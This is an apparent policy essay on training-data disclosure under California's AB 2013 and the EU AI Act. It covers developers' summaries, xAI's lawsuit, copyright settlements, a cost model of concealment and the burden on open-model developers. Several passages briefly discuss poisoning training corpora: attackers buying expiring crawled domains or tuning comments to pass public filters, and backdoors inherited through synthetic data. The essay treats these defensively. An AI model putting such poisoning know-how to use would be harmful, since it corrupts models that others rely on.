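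- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Half of these topics begin with "whether", so a developer can answer most of those in a word or two. The law also has no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to a legislative analysis, the law would likely be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

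The table compares both laws with the ten dataset elements in the G7 list.

| G7 element | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Name and identifier | Name and link for large public datasets | Sources or owners |
| Description | General description of each kind of source | How the datasets serve the system's purpose |
| Content | Media, types of content and languages | Types of data points |
| Hash | Not required | Not required |
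| Provenance | Crawlers, collection dates and top domains | Collection dates and any cleaning |
| Statistical properties | One of three size bands per medium | Number of data points, as a range |
| Sensitivity | General description for some datasets | Copyrighted, personal and consumer data |
| Dependency relationship | Models that the developer modified or used to generate data | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
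| Licence | Whether licences exist, and how the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the developer bought or licensed the data |

Without a hash, nobody can tie either summary to a particular set of files. The G7 list includes one, and Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that this voluntary list may gain force through contracts and procurement rules. For example, the hospital could refuse to buy a model without such a record.

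### What developers have filed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. It lists public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens". Some of the data "may be protected by copyright". OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. A reader familiar with language models could have guessed almost everything in the summary except these dates.

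OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the EU template, is much more useful. OpenAI completed it on 2 September, the day before the model's European release. The model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and some of the data may be as recent as 6 August. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block its future visits. OpenAI also names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. If researchers found a backdoor in one of these, the hospital would know to ask whether GPT-6 Astra had inherited it.

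Other answers fall short of what the template asks for. OpenAI names Common Crawl but doesn't link to it or identify the snapshots. The question about licences has boxes for yes and no, and OpenAI added a third, "Other". It fills the field for domain names with kinds of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", but no domains. The novelist learns that OpenAI used a US government list of notorious piracy sites to help filter its data, but she can't tell whether the crawl included her publisher's site or a pirate library that isn't on that list.

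The two OpenAI summaries are also hard to reconcile. The European one says that crawled data was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, while the Californian one says that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so either someone else collected the earliest pages or the European dates refer to something other than when OpenAI collected them. Neither summary explains the discrepancy, though there may be an innocent reason for it.

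Google handles the domain field the same way in its summary for Gemma 4, writing that the most relevant domains include public websites in the "educational, government, legal, and research sectors".

This was the general pattern. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared five days after enforcement began. The lab found 39 summaries, none of which named the specific websites the developer had crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl didn't identify the version, and Mistral didn't name its crawler. Only one of the summaries came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab thought another 20 models should have had summaries. It mostly gave the summaries it found a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. These grades are preliminary and reflect the lab's own reading of the law, but anyone can check that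 the domain names are missing.

Anthropic's California disclosure is longer than OpenAI's. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, says it may be the best among its peers but still finds it close to useless. Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. For collection dates, Anthropic refers readers to each model's documentation, but Johnston found none in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also says that the data may include aggregate consumer information to the extent that its sources do, which would be true of any dataset. Johnston suspects that Claude wrote the text, because an AI detector classified all of it as machine-written. The omissions matter more than who wrote it. Anthropic bought and scanned large numbers of printed books, but Johnston couldn't find them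 in its list of sources.

A form with a heading for each topic doesn't necessarily produce better answers. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the statutory topics in order, but under sources it lists only "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. According to Orr, its December 2025 edition also found that training data was still among the most opaque areas, particularly how companies acquire it and what it is like. The index's criteria are more demanding than either law's. One is whether a company discloses the five largest sources of data from its own users, whereas the EU template requires only a general description of the products involved. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google zero on this criterion.

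### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California in December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense*. The company makes three main arguments. The first is that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The second is that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also argues that the law is too vague to follow, since it doesn't define "dataset" or say how much detail a summary needs.

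Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He held that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. US courts give states more freedom to regulate such speech, but the state still has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

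PPC Land (2026) reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but that xAI's claim failed at this stage because it had not identified any precisely enough. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a high-level summary makes such a claim difficult because a general description is harder to protect than a recipe, which a competitor can copy.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that the law remains in force. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California's attorney general replied that the law requires facts that help consumers compare models, which he called "classic commercial speech" in a filing that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes.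 The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be lenient towards laws that require accurate information about products. One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

If the summaries can be as general as California argues, they reveal fewer secrets but also give people less help in choosing a model. Bernal said that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning in the end, and that evidence might show that such summaries are of limited use to consumers. Vague filings from OpenAI and Anthropic would be good evidence of that. If California wins by stressing how little the law requires, it may find it harder to insist on more detail later.

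### Books3 and Anthropic's settlement

Naming a training dataset can give plaintiffs evidence against the developer. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model named Books3, the collection of 196,640 pirated books, as training data. In July, several authors sued Meta and cited that paper. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of that paper before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't fully explain the change. Meta has not named the pretraining datasets of its later Llama models either.

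Anthropic has paid the most so far. Litigation revealed that it had downloaded pirated books from Books3 and two larger libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, as Johnston recounts. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The legal outcome therefore depended on where the books came from, which is what a provenance field records. The judge left Books3 out of the class action, partly because its files made the books hard to identify, so poor records may have reduced the settlement.

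The same reasoning applies to lists of domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and AI Accountability Lab found no domains in Anthropic's European summary. Listing reddit.com would have given Reddit evidence to use in court. Orr also argues that copyright lawsuits have encouraged developers to be opaque.

Developers have lobbied against rules that would expose them further. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that an OpenAI representative asked California's legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

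### The developer's choice in numbers

Suppose a developer has trained on pirated novels and is deciding whether to list them. Let *d* be the chance that someone discovers an omission and the developer has to pay for it. *F* is the fine for a false summary, *L* is the expected bill from lawsuits once the source is known, and *T* is the value of the trade secrets that an honest summary would reveal. Then:

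expected cost of hiding the source = d × (F + L)

expected cost of disclosing it = L + T

A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion would face a maximum European fine of 3% of turnover, or $600 million. In this example, *L* is $1.5 billion, the size of Anthropic's settlement, and *T* is $200 million, an invented figure.

| Chance of discovery | Cost of hiding | Cost of disclosing | Fine that would make the costs equal |
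|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | $210 million | $1.7 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 50% | $1.05 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 90% | $1.89 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.4 billion |

With a maximum fine of $600 million, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 81%. Outside tests are weak, especially for books that few people quote, so the chance is probably much lower. At 10%, the fine would have to exceed three quarters of the company's turnover to make disclosure cheaper.

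If a developer's data are entirely lawful, *L* is zero, but disclosure would still cost it $200 million in trade secrets. If vagueness breaks the rules, its expected cost is *d* × $600 million, so the developer stays vague unless the chance of a maximum fine is above one in three. Anyone can see that a summary contains no domain names, so the uncertainty is whether the AI Office will act.

The timing of the first European summaries fits this account. The duty to publish began in August 2025, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found in December that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models with only brief descriptions of their data. The report suggested that each company was waiting for another to publish a full summary first. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after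 the model came out and three days before the AI Office could impose fines.

The formula leaves out some reasons to disclose. A hospital might pay more for a model with a good record, and a company caught lying could lose customers as well as money. The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker, although the engineers who know the data may never speak to the lawyers who write the summary. These factors could change the result for a developer with lawful data, but they are less likely to outweigh a $1.5 billion cost.

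### Ways to comply and reveal little

A developer may not need to lie, because the rules leave several ways to keep a source out of sight.

The simplest way to disclose little is to name only broad categories. "Publicly available data", for example, covers both a government website and a pirate library that anyone can visit. Such categories probably satisfy California's requirement for a "high-level summary", but the EU template asks for domain names, so a developer that lists only sectors is relying on the AI Office to accept less detail.

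In a very large corpus, even a large dataset can fall below the 3% threshold. Books3 contains roughly 26 billion tokens, assuming 130,000 tokens per book. In the example corpus, that would be about a tenth of the text, and the developer would have to name it as a large public dataset. But if a frontier developer used 10 trillion tokens of public datasets, Books3 would make up only 0.26% of them. The developer could then cover it in a general description of its smaller datasets, where the template recommends mentioning copyrighted content but doesn't require it.

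Buying data from a third party also reduces what a developer has to reveal. If a developer pays a company to crawl the web, the rules on domains still apply. But if the developer buys an existing private collection, it has to name the collection only if the name is publicly known. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes "N/A" in the field for publicly known private datasets and describes the others as spanning "a diverse set of domains and contexts". A buyer may also prefer not to ask which websites the seller copied, even though the seller knows.

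A developer could also have a model paraphrase every pirated novel and then train only on the paraphrases. Developers filling in the European form have to name the model that produced the synthetic text. They may also have to describe that model's own training data in general terms, partly to stop them from using synthetic data to avoid the other questions. However, the form has no field for the texts that the model rewrote. A developer acting in good faith would mention the novels somewhere, but one that wanted to hide them could argue that it had trained only on synthetic data.

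Finally, a developer can write the record long after training. By then some engineers may have left, and the lawyers know which sources have led to lawsuits. Orr points out that a tidy account written afterwards hides that the decisions were open to challenge. A developer that didn't log a hash of its corpus during training also can't prove later that the record describes the files it trained on.

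### The case for confidentiality

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A competitor that knew the proportions of a developer's data sources could skip the experiments used to choose them, which is why the European Commission doesn't ask for the exact mix. Licensed archives can be secrets too, since a rival that learns about a deal may approach the same publisher.

The argument is weaker for a plain list of domains. Open Future believes that all the major developers pretrain on roughly the same public web data, so their lists would be nearly identical and reveal no real secrets. That is plausible for the largest sites, though nobody can confirm it while the lists are unpublished. If it is true, xAI's rivals would learn little from its list.

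A detailed public list would also help attackers. Someone who knew which domains a developer crawls, and when, could buy the ones about to expire or post comments on the sites that supply the most text. A public index of documents may also lead people to private information or illegal images, as the links in LAION-5B could. These dangers are a reason to restrict who can see the full list, but not to keep it from a regulator.

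Orr raises a different objection, that even a detailed list would not make developers accountable, because it shows what they included but not why. A reader might learn that a filter removed most pages in a certain dialect, but not whether the developer noticed, tested alternatives or decided the loss was acceptable. Orr thinks people need those reasons to contest the decision.

This objection is strong for someone studying bias, but weaker for the novelist, who only needs to know whether her book was in the corpus. Reasons are also hard to check. When Hong and colleagues studied how developers justify using other people's datasets and models, common answers were performance, data quality, efficiency and established practice. A law that required reasons might produce many more answers like these. Internal records from the time, such as the results of tests a team ran before choosing a filter,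 would be harder to invent and more useful to an auditor.

### Which remedies could change the choice

Confidential filing would reduce the loss of trade secrets. The US Commerce Department offers a precedent in its rule on connected vehicles, which restricts parts linked to China or Russia. According to Morgan Lewis, the department first proposed that companies submit a bill of materials with their annual declarations. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department instead let them certify that they had checked their supply chains and keep the supporting documents to provide on request.

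An AI developer could similarly keep a full list of documents for the regulator and publish only a summary. But the list would help nobody unless someone searched it, and the AI Office has no plans to check for individual works. A search service could solve this by letting the novelist check whether her book is in the corpus without showing her the rest. The developer would then face the same lawsuits as if it had published the list, so it would still have a reason to leave out pirated books.

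A safe harbour would reduce the liability itself. For example, a law could cap damages at $300 million for a developer that discloses everything by a certain date, while one that hides a source would still face the full $1.5 billion. With the same invented company, the effects would be:

| Policy | Cost of disclosing | Chance of discovery above which disclosure is cheaper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Present position | $1.7 billion | 81% |
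| Confidential filing, no loss of trade secrets | $1.5 billion | 71% |
| Safe harbour only | $500 million | 24% |
| Both | $300 million | 14% |

A safe harbour would reward piracy at authors' expense if hidden sources were likely enough to be discovered. With a 15% chance of discovery, authors could expect only $225 million from a developer that hid its sources, which is less than the capped $300 million. Above 20%, they would do better without the cap. A safe harbour also weakens deterrence if developers expect another one later, so it should probably cover only data collected before the law was passed.

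Audits raise the chance of discovery, because an auditor with the files can find even a single book. If a developer had put a signed root hash of the corpus in a public log before training, giving the auditor an incomplete set of files would be riskier. The hash would also prevent the developer from quietly changing the list after a lawsuit. It would reveal no trade secrets, so it is strange that neither law requires one.

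Courts already audit developers' disclosures occasionally. In one copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me" (Law360, *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). A judge can order a company to search again, but lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a little-known novelist may never have enough evidence to start one.

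Penalties for false statements would do little on their own and could make summaries vaguer. A developer that lists 40 datasets but forgets another has made a false statement, and it could avoid that risk by writing only that its data "may include" copyrighted books. Penalties therefore need to come with required fields that allow only specific answers, and with some tolerance for honest mistakes that the developer corrects promptly.

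Another approach is to let the people affected enforce the rules. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to give them the required information about its use of their works. They could claim $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. If each book in Books3 counted as one violation, the total would be about $197 million. Rights holders have more reason than a regulator to look for their own works, but they would still need a way to tell whether the developer's answer was wrong.

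Hong and colleagues recommend that developers document the models they use to generate or process their data, but none of these remedies would require it. The EU template comes closest. It covers models that generated synthetic text but excludes those that only cleaned or enriched the data. Extending it to those models would expose few trade secrets if developers named only the model and its version.

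The AI Office could start by demanding the missing domain lists. It already has the power to do so, and it doesn't need an audit to see that they are missing. The hospital could then check the lists for a compromised website, although a small site might fall outside the top 10%, and a site that reached the corpus only through Common Crawl would not have to be listed.

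## What the record costs developers of open models

A company of OpenAI's size could easily pay someone to compile a list of domains. The same rules cover universities and non-profits that give their models away, and critics often object that the rules would burden them most.

How much work a data bill of materials would create for developers of open models depends on what they mean by "open". Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data secret. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), a report on a Swiss language model, points out that these developers often reveal little about their data beyond the number of tokens. A bill of materials would require them to disclose more. A fully open model also comes with its training code and data, so its developer would mostly have to organise information that is already public.

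### What each part costs

Hashing costs almost nothing. After removing duplicates, the Allen Institute had 36.5 terabytes of web text for *Olmo 3*. At one gigabyte a second, hashing all of it would take about ten hours. Even at $2 an hour, the team's assumed price for a high-end chip, this would cost $20, compared with $2.75 million for the chips that trained the larger model. The hashes for the 3.87 billion documents in the final mix would fill 124 gigabytes. The team had already hashed 38.7 billion documents to find exact copies, but it later cut repeated passages from many of them, so it would need to hash the final text again.

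Tracking documents through the pipeline takes more work. The institute's crawler collected 238 million academic PDFs for *Olmo 3*. Extracting the text and discarding spam and non-English documents left 160 million, removing near-copies left 156 million, removing private information left 148 million, and a last set of rules left 108 million. To record what happened to each PDF, every program in the pipeline has to keep the PDF's identifier and log the result. This is fairly easy to build in at the start but much harder to reconstruct afterwards. The sources also changed so often during development that the team invented a way to update its mix without starting again, so a record written halfway through would have been wrong by the end.

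Nobody seems to have published figures for the staff time the record takes. The $2.75 million for *Olmo 3* covers only chips. A free tool can generate the outline of a record, but most of the records Erfan and colleagues generated this way had no datasets field, so somebody still has to supply the dataset information.

Clearing licences is the largest burden. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about eight terabytes that contains only public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. EleutherAI, the non-profit group that led the project, reports in a blog post of the same title that the work took two years and advice from legal experts. Automatic tools identified licences well enough for code but not for most other text.

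For web pages, the team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons marks. Many were misleading, because a page may carry the mark for a single photograph while the text remains under copyright. The team checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept only those where everything had a suitable licence. It also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. If each of these 3,000 checks took half an hour, one person would have needed nine months. At that rate, checking ten million domains would take 2,500 years.

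Despite this care, Kandpal and colleagues could not settle every case. They left out several collections because they could not be confident that the licences came from the copyright holders. They also left out text generated by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. They warn that some unsuitable text probably remains, such as passages from copyrighted books quoted in US government publications.

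A bill of materials does not require any of this clearing, since a developer can truthfully write "licence unknown" next to a million websites. But doing so may invite a lawsuit, and this legal exposure is the fourth cost.

Legal costs range from nothing to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A claim for one hundredth of that sum, $15 million, would still be more than five times the chip bill for the larger *Olmo 3* model. Kandpal and colleagues say copyright complaints have already led to takedowns of public datasets, including the Pile, EleutherAI's earlier corpus. EleutherAI reports that researchers at some companies said lawsuits kept them from publishing work on training data. It believes the lawsuits have greatly reduced disclosure without changing how developers obtain their data.

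### What three fully open projects disclosed

The *Olmo 3* team published the number of documents and tokens from each source, the pool of text it selected from, the final mix, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Xu and colleagues gave Olmo 3 69 points out of 100 for disclosure on 20 ethical topics, compared with 22 for Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from China. However, publishing a corpus does not answer every question about how a developer made a model. Xu and colleagues found no evidence about whether the people who wrote the text had consented, and *Olmo 3* omits carbon emissions, which the reports on the first two OLMo models included.

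Apertus comes from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its first version trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team followed websites' instructions to AI crawlers and applied the instructions it found in January 2025 to older crawls. It left some tokens out of the training objective to keep the model from memorizing long passages word for word. This protects authors, but it would also keep an outsider from proving that the model had trained on a book by getting it to reproduce the text. The harm is small here because the outsider can search the published data instead.

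The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, includes a link, a description and a licence for each large dataset, as well as a link to a full list of the pretraining datasets. But the institute ticked "yes" for using crawlers and for creating synthetic data without giving further details, and it had not yet published the code that prepared the training text for Apertus 1.5.

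The licences are also less certain than they look. The institute lists FineWeb-2, a large web dataset, under the ODC-By licence. Kandpal and colleagues explain that this licence covers the collection but not the individual pages. The institute's policy excludes share-alike licences, yet it lists one speech dataset as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY" without saying which part it used.

*Olmo 3* includes a table of scores for fully open and open-weight models on the same tests, taken before instruction tuning turns the models into assistants.

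| Model | Training data | Maths | Code | Science questions | Other multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Public | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| K2-V2, 70 billion | Public | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 | 84.0 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | Public | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Not public | 62.0 | 36.3 | 80.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | Not public | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 | 89.3 |

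K2-V2, a fully open model from the LLM360 project, has the best maths score in the table, so publishing the data does not prevent a good result. Apertus probably scores low partly because about 40% of its data is not in English, while most of these tests are in English. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that it scored highest among fully open models on multilingual tests. Excluding websites that had opted out may also have lowered its scores, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

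The Common Pile gives a better idea of how strict licensing affects model performance. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. FineWeb, an unlicensed web corpus, gave the best results on most tests. The Common Pile did better on two tests of academic knowledge but badly on some tests of everyday reasoning, perhaps because few people put open licences on blogs about hobbies or sport.

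The team then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. On more than half of the tests, it beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. Qwen3 8B did better than Comma on most tests, but it had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. To train a second version of Comma on two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Openly licensed text therefore seems good enough to train a competitive small model, but there may be too little of it to train a large one.

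### What outsiders can do with an open corpus

Once a corpus is public, people can trace a model's output to its training data. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace searches the training data for long passages that match a model's answer word for word, and shows the documents that contain them. If a hospital's assistant recommended a strange dose, a doctor could check whether the sentence appears in the training data. A match would not prove that a particular document caused the answer, because the same sentence might appear in thousands of others. The search would also miss a document that gave the same advice in different words.

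Open data also makes security research possible. Graf and colleagues could estimate how often a stranger's comment gets through the Allen Institute's filters because the institute had published the filters. Four of the five researchers also worked on *Olmo 3*, so the study is not independent, but anyone can repeat it. Independent groups have also used open corpora. Zarzecki and colleagues could tell that some of their tests had given false positives for OLMo 2 only because its training data were public. The Apertus team added synthetic texts to its pretraining data for research on poisoning and memorisation, then published those texts.

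Attackers can use the same material. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run the public filters on a poisoned comment before posting it, which is much harder when a company keeps its filters secret. But poisoned documents are easier to find if thousands of people can search the corpus.

### Which duties the EU waives

The EU's AI Act excuses many open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and from giving documentation to companies that build on their models. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which are mostly the largest ones.

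Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, but the exemption does not require them to publish the data itself. A company that releases its weights but not its corpus can therefore get the same exemption as the Allen Institute, which releases both.

Some small models escape these duties altogether. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a language model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations. A common estimate is:

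operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

This gives about 8 × 10²² for the longer Comma run, just below the threshold, and about 10²⁴ for the larger *Olmo 3* model, ten times the threshold.

The summary is fairly short. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe a six-page blank form in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, and the completed form for Apertus 1.5 has eight pages. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. An early count in ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* showed that the first four providers to publish had all released small or open-source models.

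Fully open developers have also produced some of the best summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* covered 80 summaries by December, though some had not yet been graded. The first Apertus model received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and two small French developers, Pleias and OpenLLM France, did about as well. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Some open-weight models did worse. DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ on both measures, and Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D and an F. The lab could not find a summary for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS.

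### Whether a mandate would hurt the wrong developers

The first argument against a mandate is that its fixed costs would weigh most on developers with small budgets. If the record and a legal review cost $300,000, an invented figure, they would add 11% to the chip bill for the larger *Olmo 3* model, but only 0.06% to the costs of a company that spends $500 million on a model. A non-profit may also have no lawyers of its own.

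Developers who publish their data also take a risk that others avoid. The novelist can search the *Olmo 3* corpus for a sentence from her book and complain to the Allen Institute if she finds it, but she cannot search OpenAI's corpus. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* says that disclosures required by the EU may expose developers to lawsuits in other countries.

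Supporters of a mandate can reply that fully open developers already disclose more than any current law requires, so a new rule would mainly affect companies that disclose little. The first European summaries support this, as does the lab's list of 46 models with missing summaries, more than half of which come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But these companies also release a lot of models. The list also includes three models from Almawave, a much smaller Italian company, so small developers do not always comply either.

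The reply is convincing if the law only requires developers to list what they used. The *Olmo 3* team could do this without collecting any new data. If the law also required proof of a licence for every document, the team would probably have to discard most of its web pages, and only projects like the Common Pile could comply easily. Lawmakers who call both requirements "transparency" could seriously harm the developers who already disclose the most.

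A mandate that made closed companies name their sources would also remove some of the legal advantage they now gain from staying vague.

### Models built on someone else's model

Most people who adapt a language model never see its pretraining corpus. Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model on 10 million tokens of medical notes and sells it to a hospital. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the company can account for less than a millionth of the training text. Even if the company did everything right, it might be unable to tell the hospital whether the model learned from a poisoned website.

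Under EU law, someone who modifies a model has to document only the modification. The Commission's guidelines generally treat that person as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger *Olmo 3* model, that would take training on roughly 1.8 trillion more tokens. Hardly any company that fine-tunes a model will do this, so the hospital depends on whatever the original developer published.

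When the original developer has published its data, a link may be enough. Xu and colleagues found only six instruction-tuned models that declared any datasets, and five of these listed only data from later training. They followed links to earlier models and found declared pretraining data for four of the five, but the fifth linked back to itself.

The medical company could write a useful record without knowing what data the original model was pretrained on. It could identify that model by name and hash, list its own medical data, and mark the pretraining data as unknown. If someone later discovers a backdoor in the original model, the hospital would know that its own model may be affected.

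A law that instead required everyone to provide a complete pretraining list would make it illegal to build on most open-weight models. Developers would have to switch to fully open models, which is already possible in some fields. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, researchers there used Apertus as one of the starting points for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models. But a hospital may get worse answers if a rule makes it choose a model for its documentation alone.

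### Models from other countries

The EU rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. They seem to have had some effect. By August, the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Their grades ranged from C+ to D, so the rules have done more to get these companies to file summaries than to make the summaries useful. The lab lists Qwen and Kimi neither among the summaries it found nor among those it considers missing.

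A regulator has less power over a foreign company with no business in Europe. It could ask websites to remove the model, but could not recall copies already downloaded. It could also forbid European companies to use the model, but that would punish them for lacking information they cannot obtain. Such a ban could also deprive them of some of the strongest open models. In the *Olmo 3* comparison of large open-weight base models, Qwen 2.5 and ByteDance's Seed have the highest scores for maths and code.

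A narrower rule would let most people use a poorly documented model but require extra care where mistakes are dangerous. A newspaper could use one to draft headlines, but a hospital would have to test it more heavily, restrict what it can do, or choose another model. The rule would give the foreign developer a commercial reason to publish a better record, though it would not reveal the missing data.

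### Cheaper ways to get a record

Governments could set different duties for different developers. A fully open developer could file a link to its corpus and a signed hash, and a closed company could file a detailed list of its sources. Someone who fine-tunes a model would name the original and list only the new data. Relief from other paperwork should depend on whether the data are public, though the current European exemption does not. Otherwise, a large company could reduce its duties by releasing weights without revealing anything about its corpus.

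Developers could also share the work. *Olmo 3* and Apertus 1.5 both use FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and Stack-Edu, a collection of code. If documenting such a dataset took 1,500 hours and 20 developers each did it separately, they would spend 30,000 hours. A shared record would take 1,500 hours, plus the time each developer spent describing its own filters.

However, a mistake in a shared record would reach everyone who used it. Xu and colleagues also found that two Qwen models linked to repositories that now describe a later generation of models. A shared record therefore needs a fixed version and a hash, so that a link a developer adds in 2026 does not lead to a dataset somebody changed in 2028.

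Public funding could pay for the parts small teams cannot afford. CyberInsider's *Switzerland launches Apertus a public open source AI model built for privacy* reports that the project used public money and more than 10 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that is worth over $20 million. In AIhub's *Apertus a fully open transparent multilingual language model* (2025), Joshua Tan, who leads a project that provides access to public models, compares public AI to highways, water and electricity. The Apertus team does not aim to compete with the best private models, so public funding would give people a well-documented alternative but would not make the leading companies disclose anything.

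Clearing licences may be a better use of public money than training more models, because many developers can reuse the result. Libraries could help too. The Common Pile includes almost 300,000 public-domain books from the Library of Congress and the Internet Archive, many scanned with old text-recognition software. EleutherAI expects that reprocessing them with current software would greatly improve the text.

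Even then, some legal risk would remain. Many open licences require users to credit the author, which is difficult for a model trained on millions of documents. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* concludes that sharing text on this scale would require a change in the law to protect developers from liability for minor breaches. Such protection could cover a developer that publishes its corpus, checks licences carefully and removes reported mistakes, but exclude one that knowingly downloads a pirate library.
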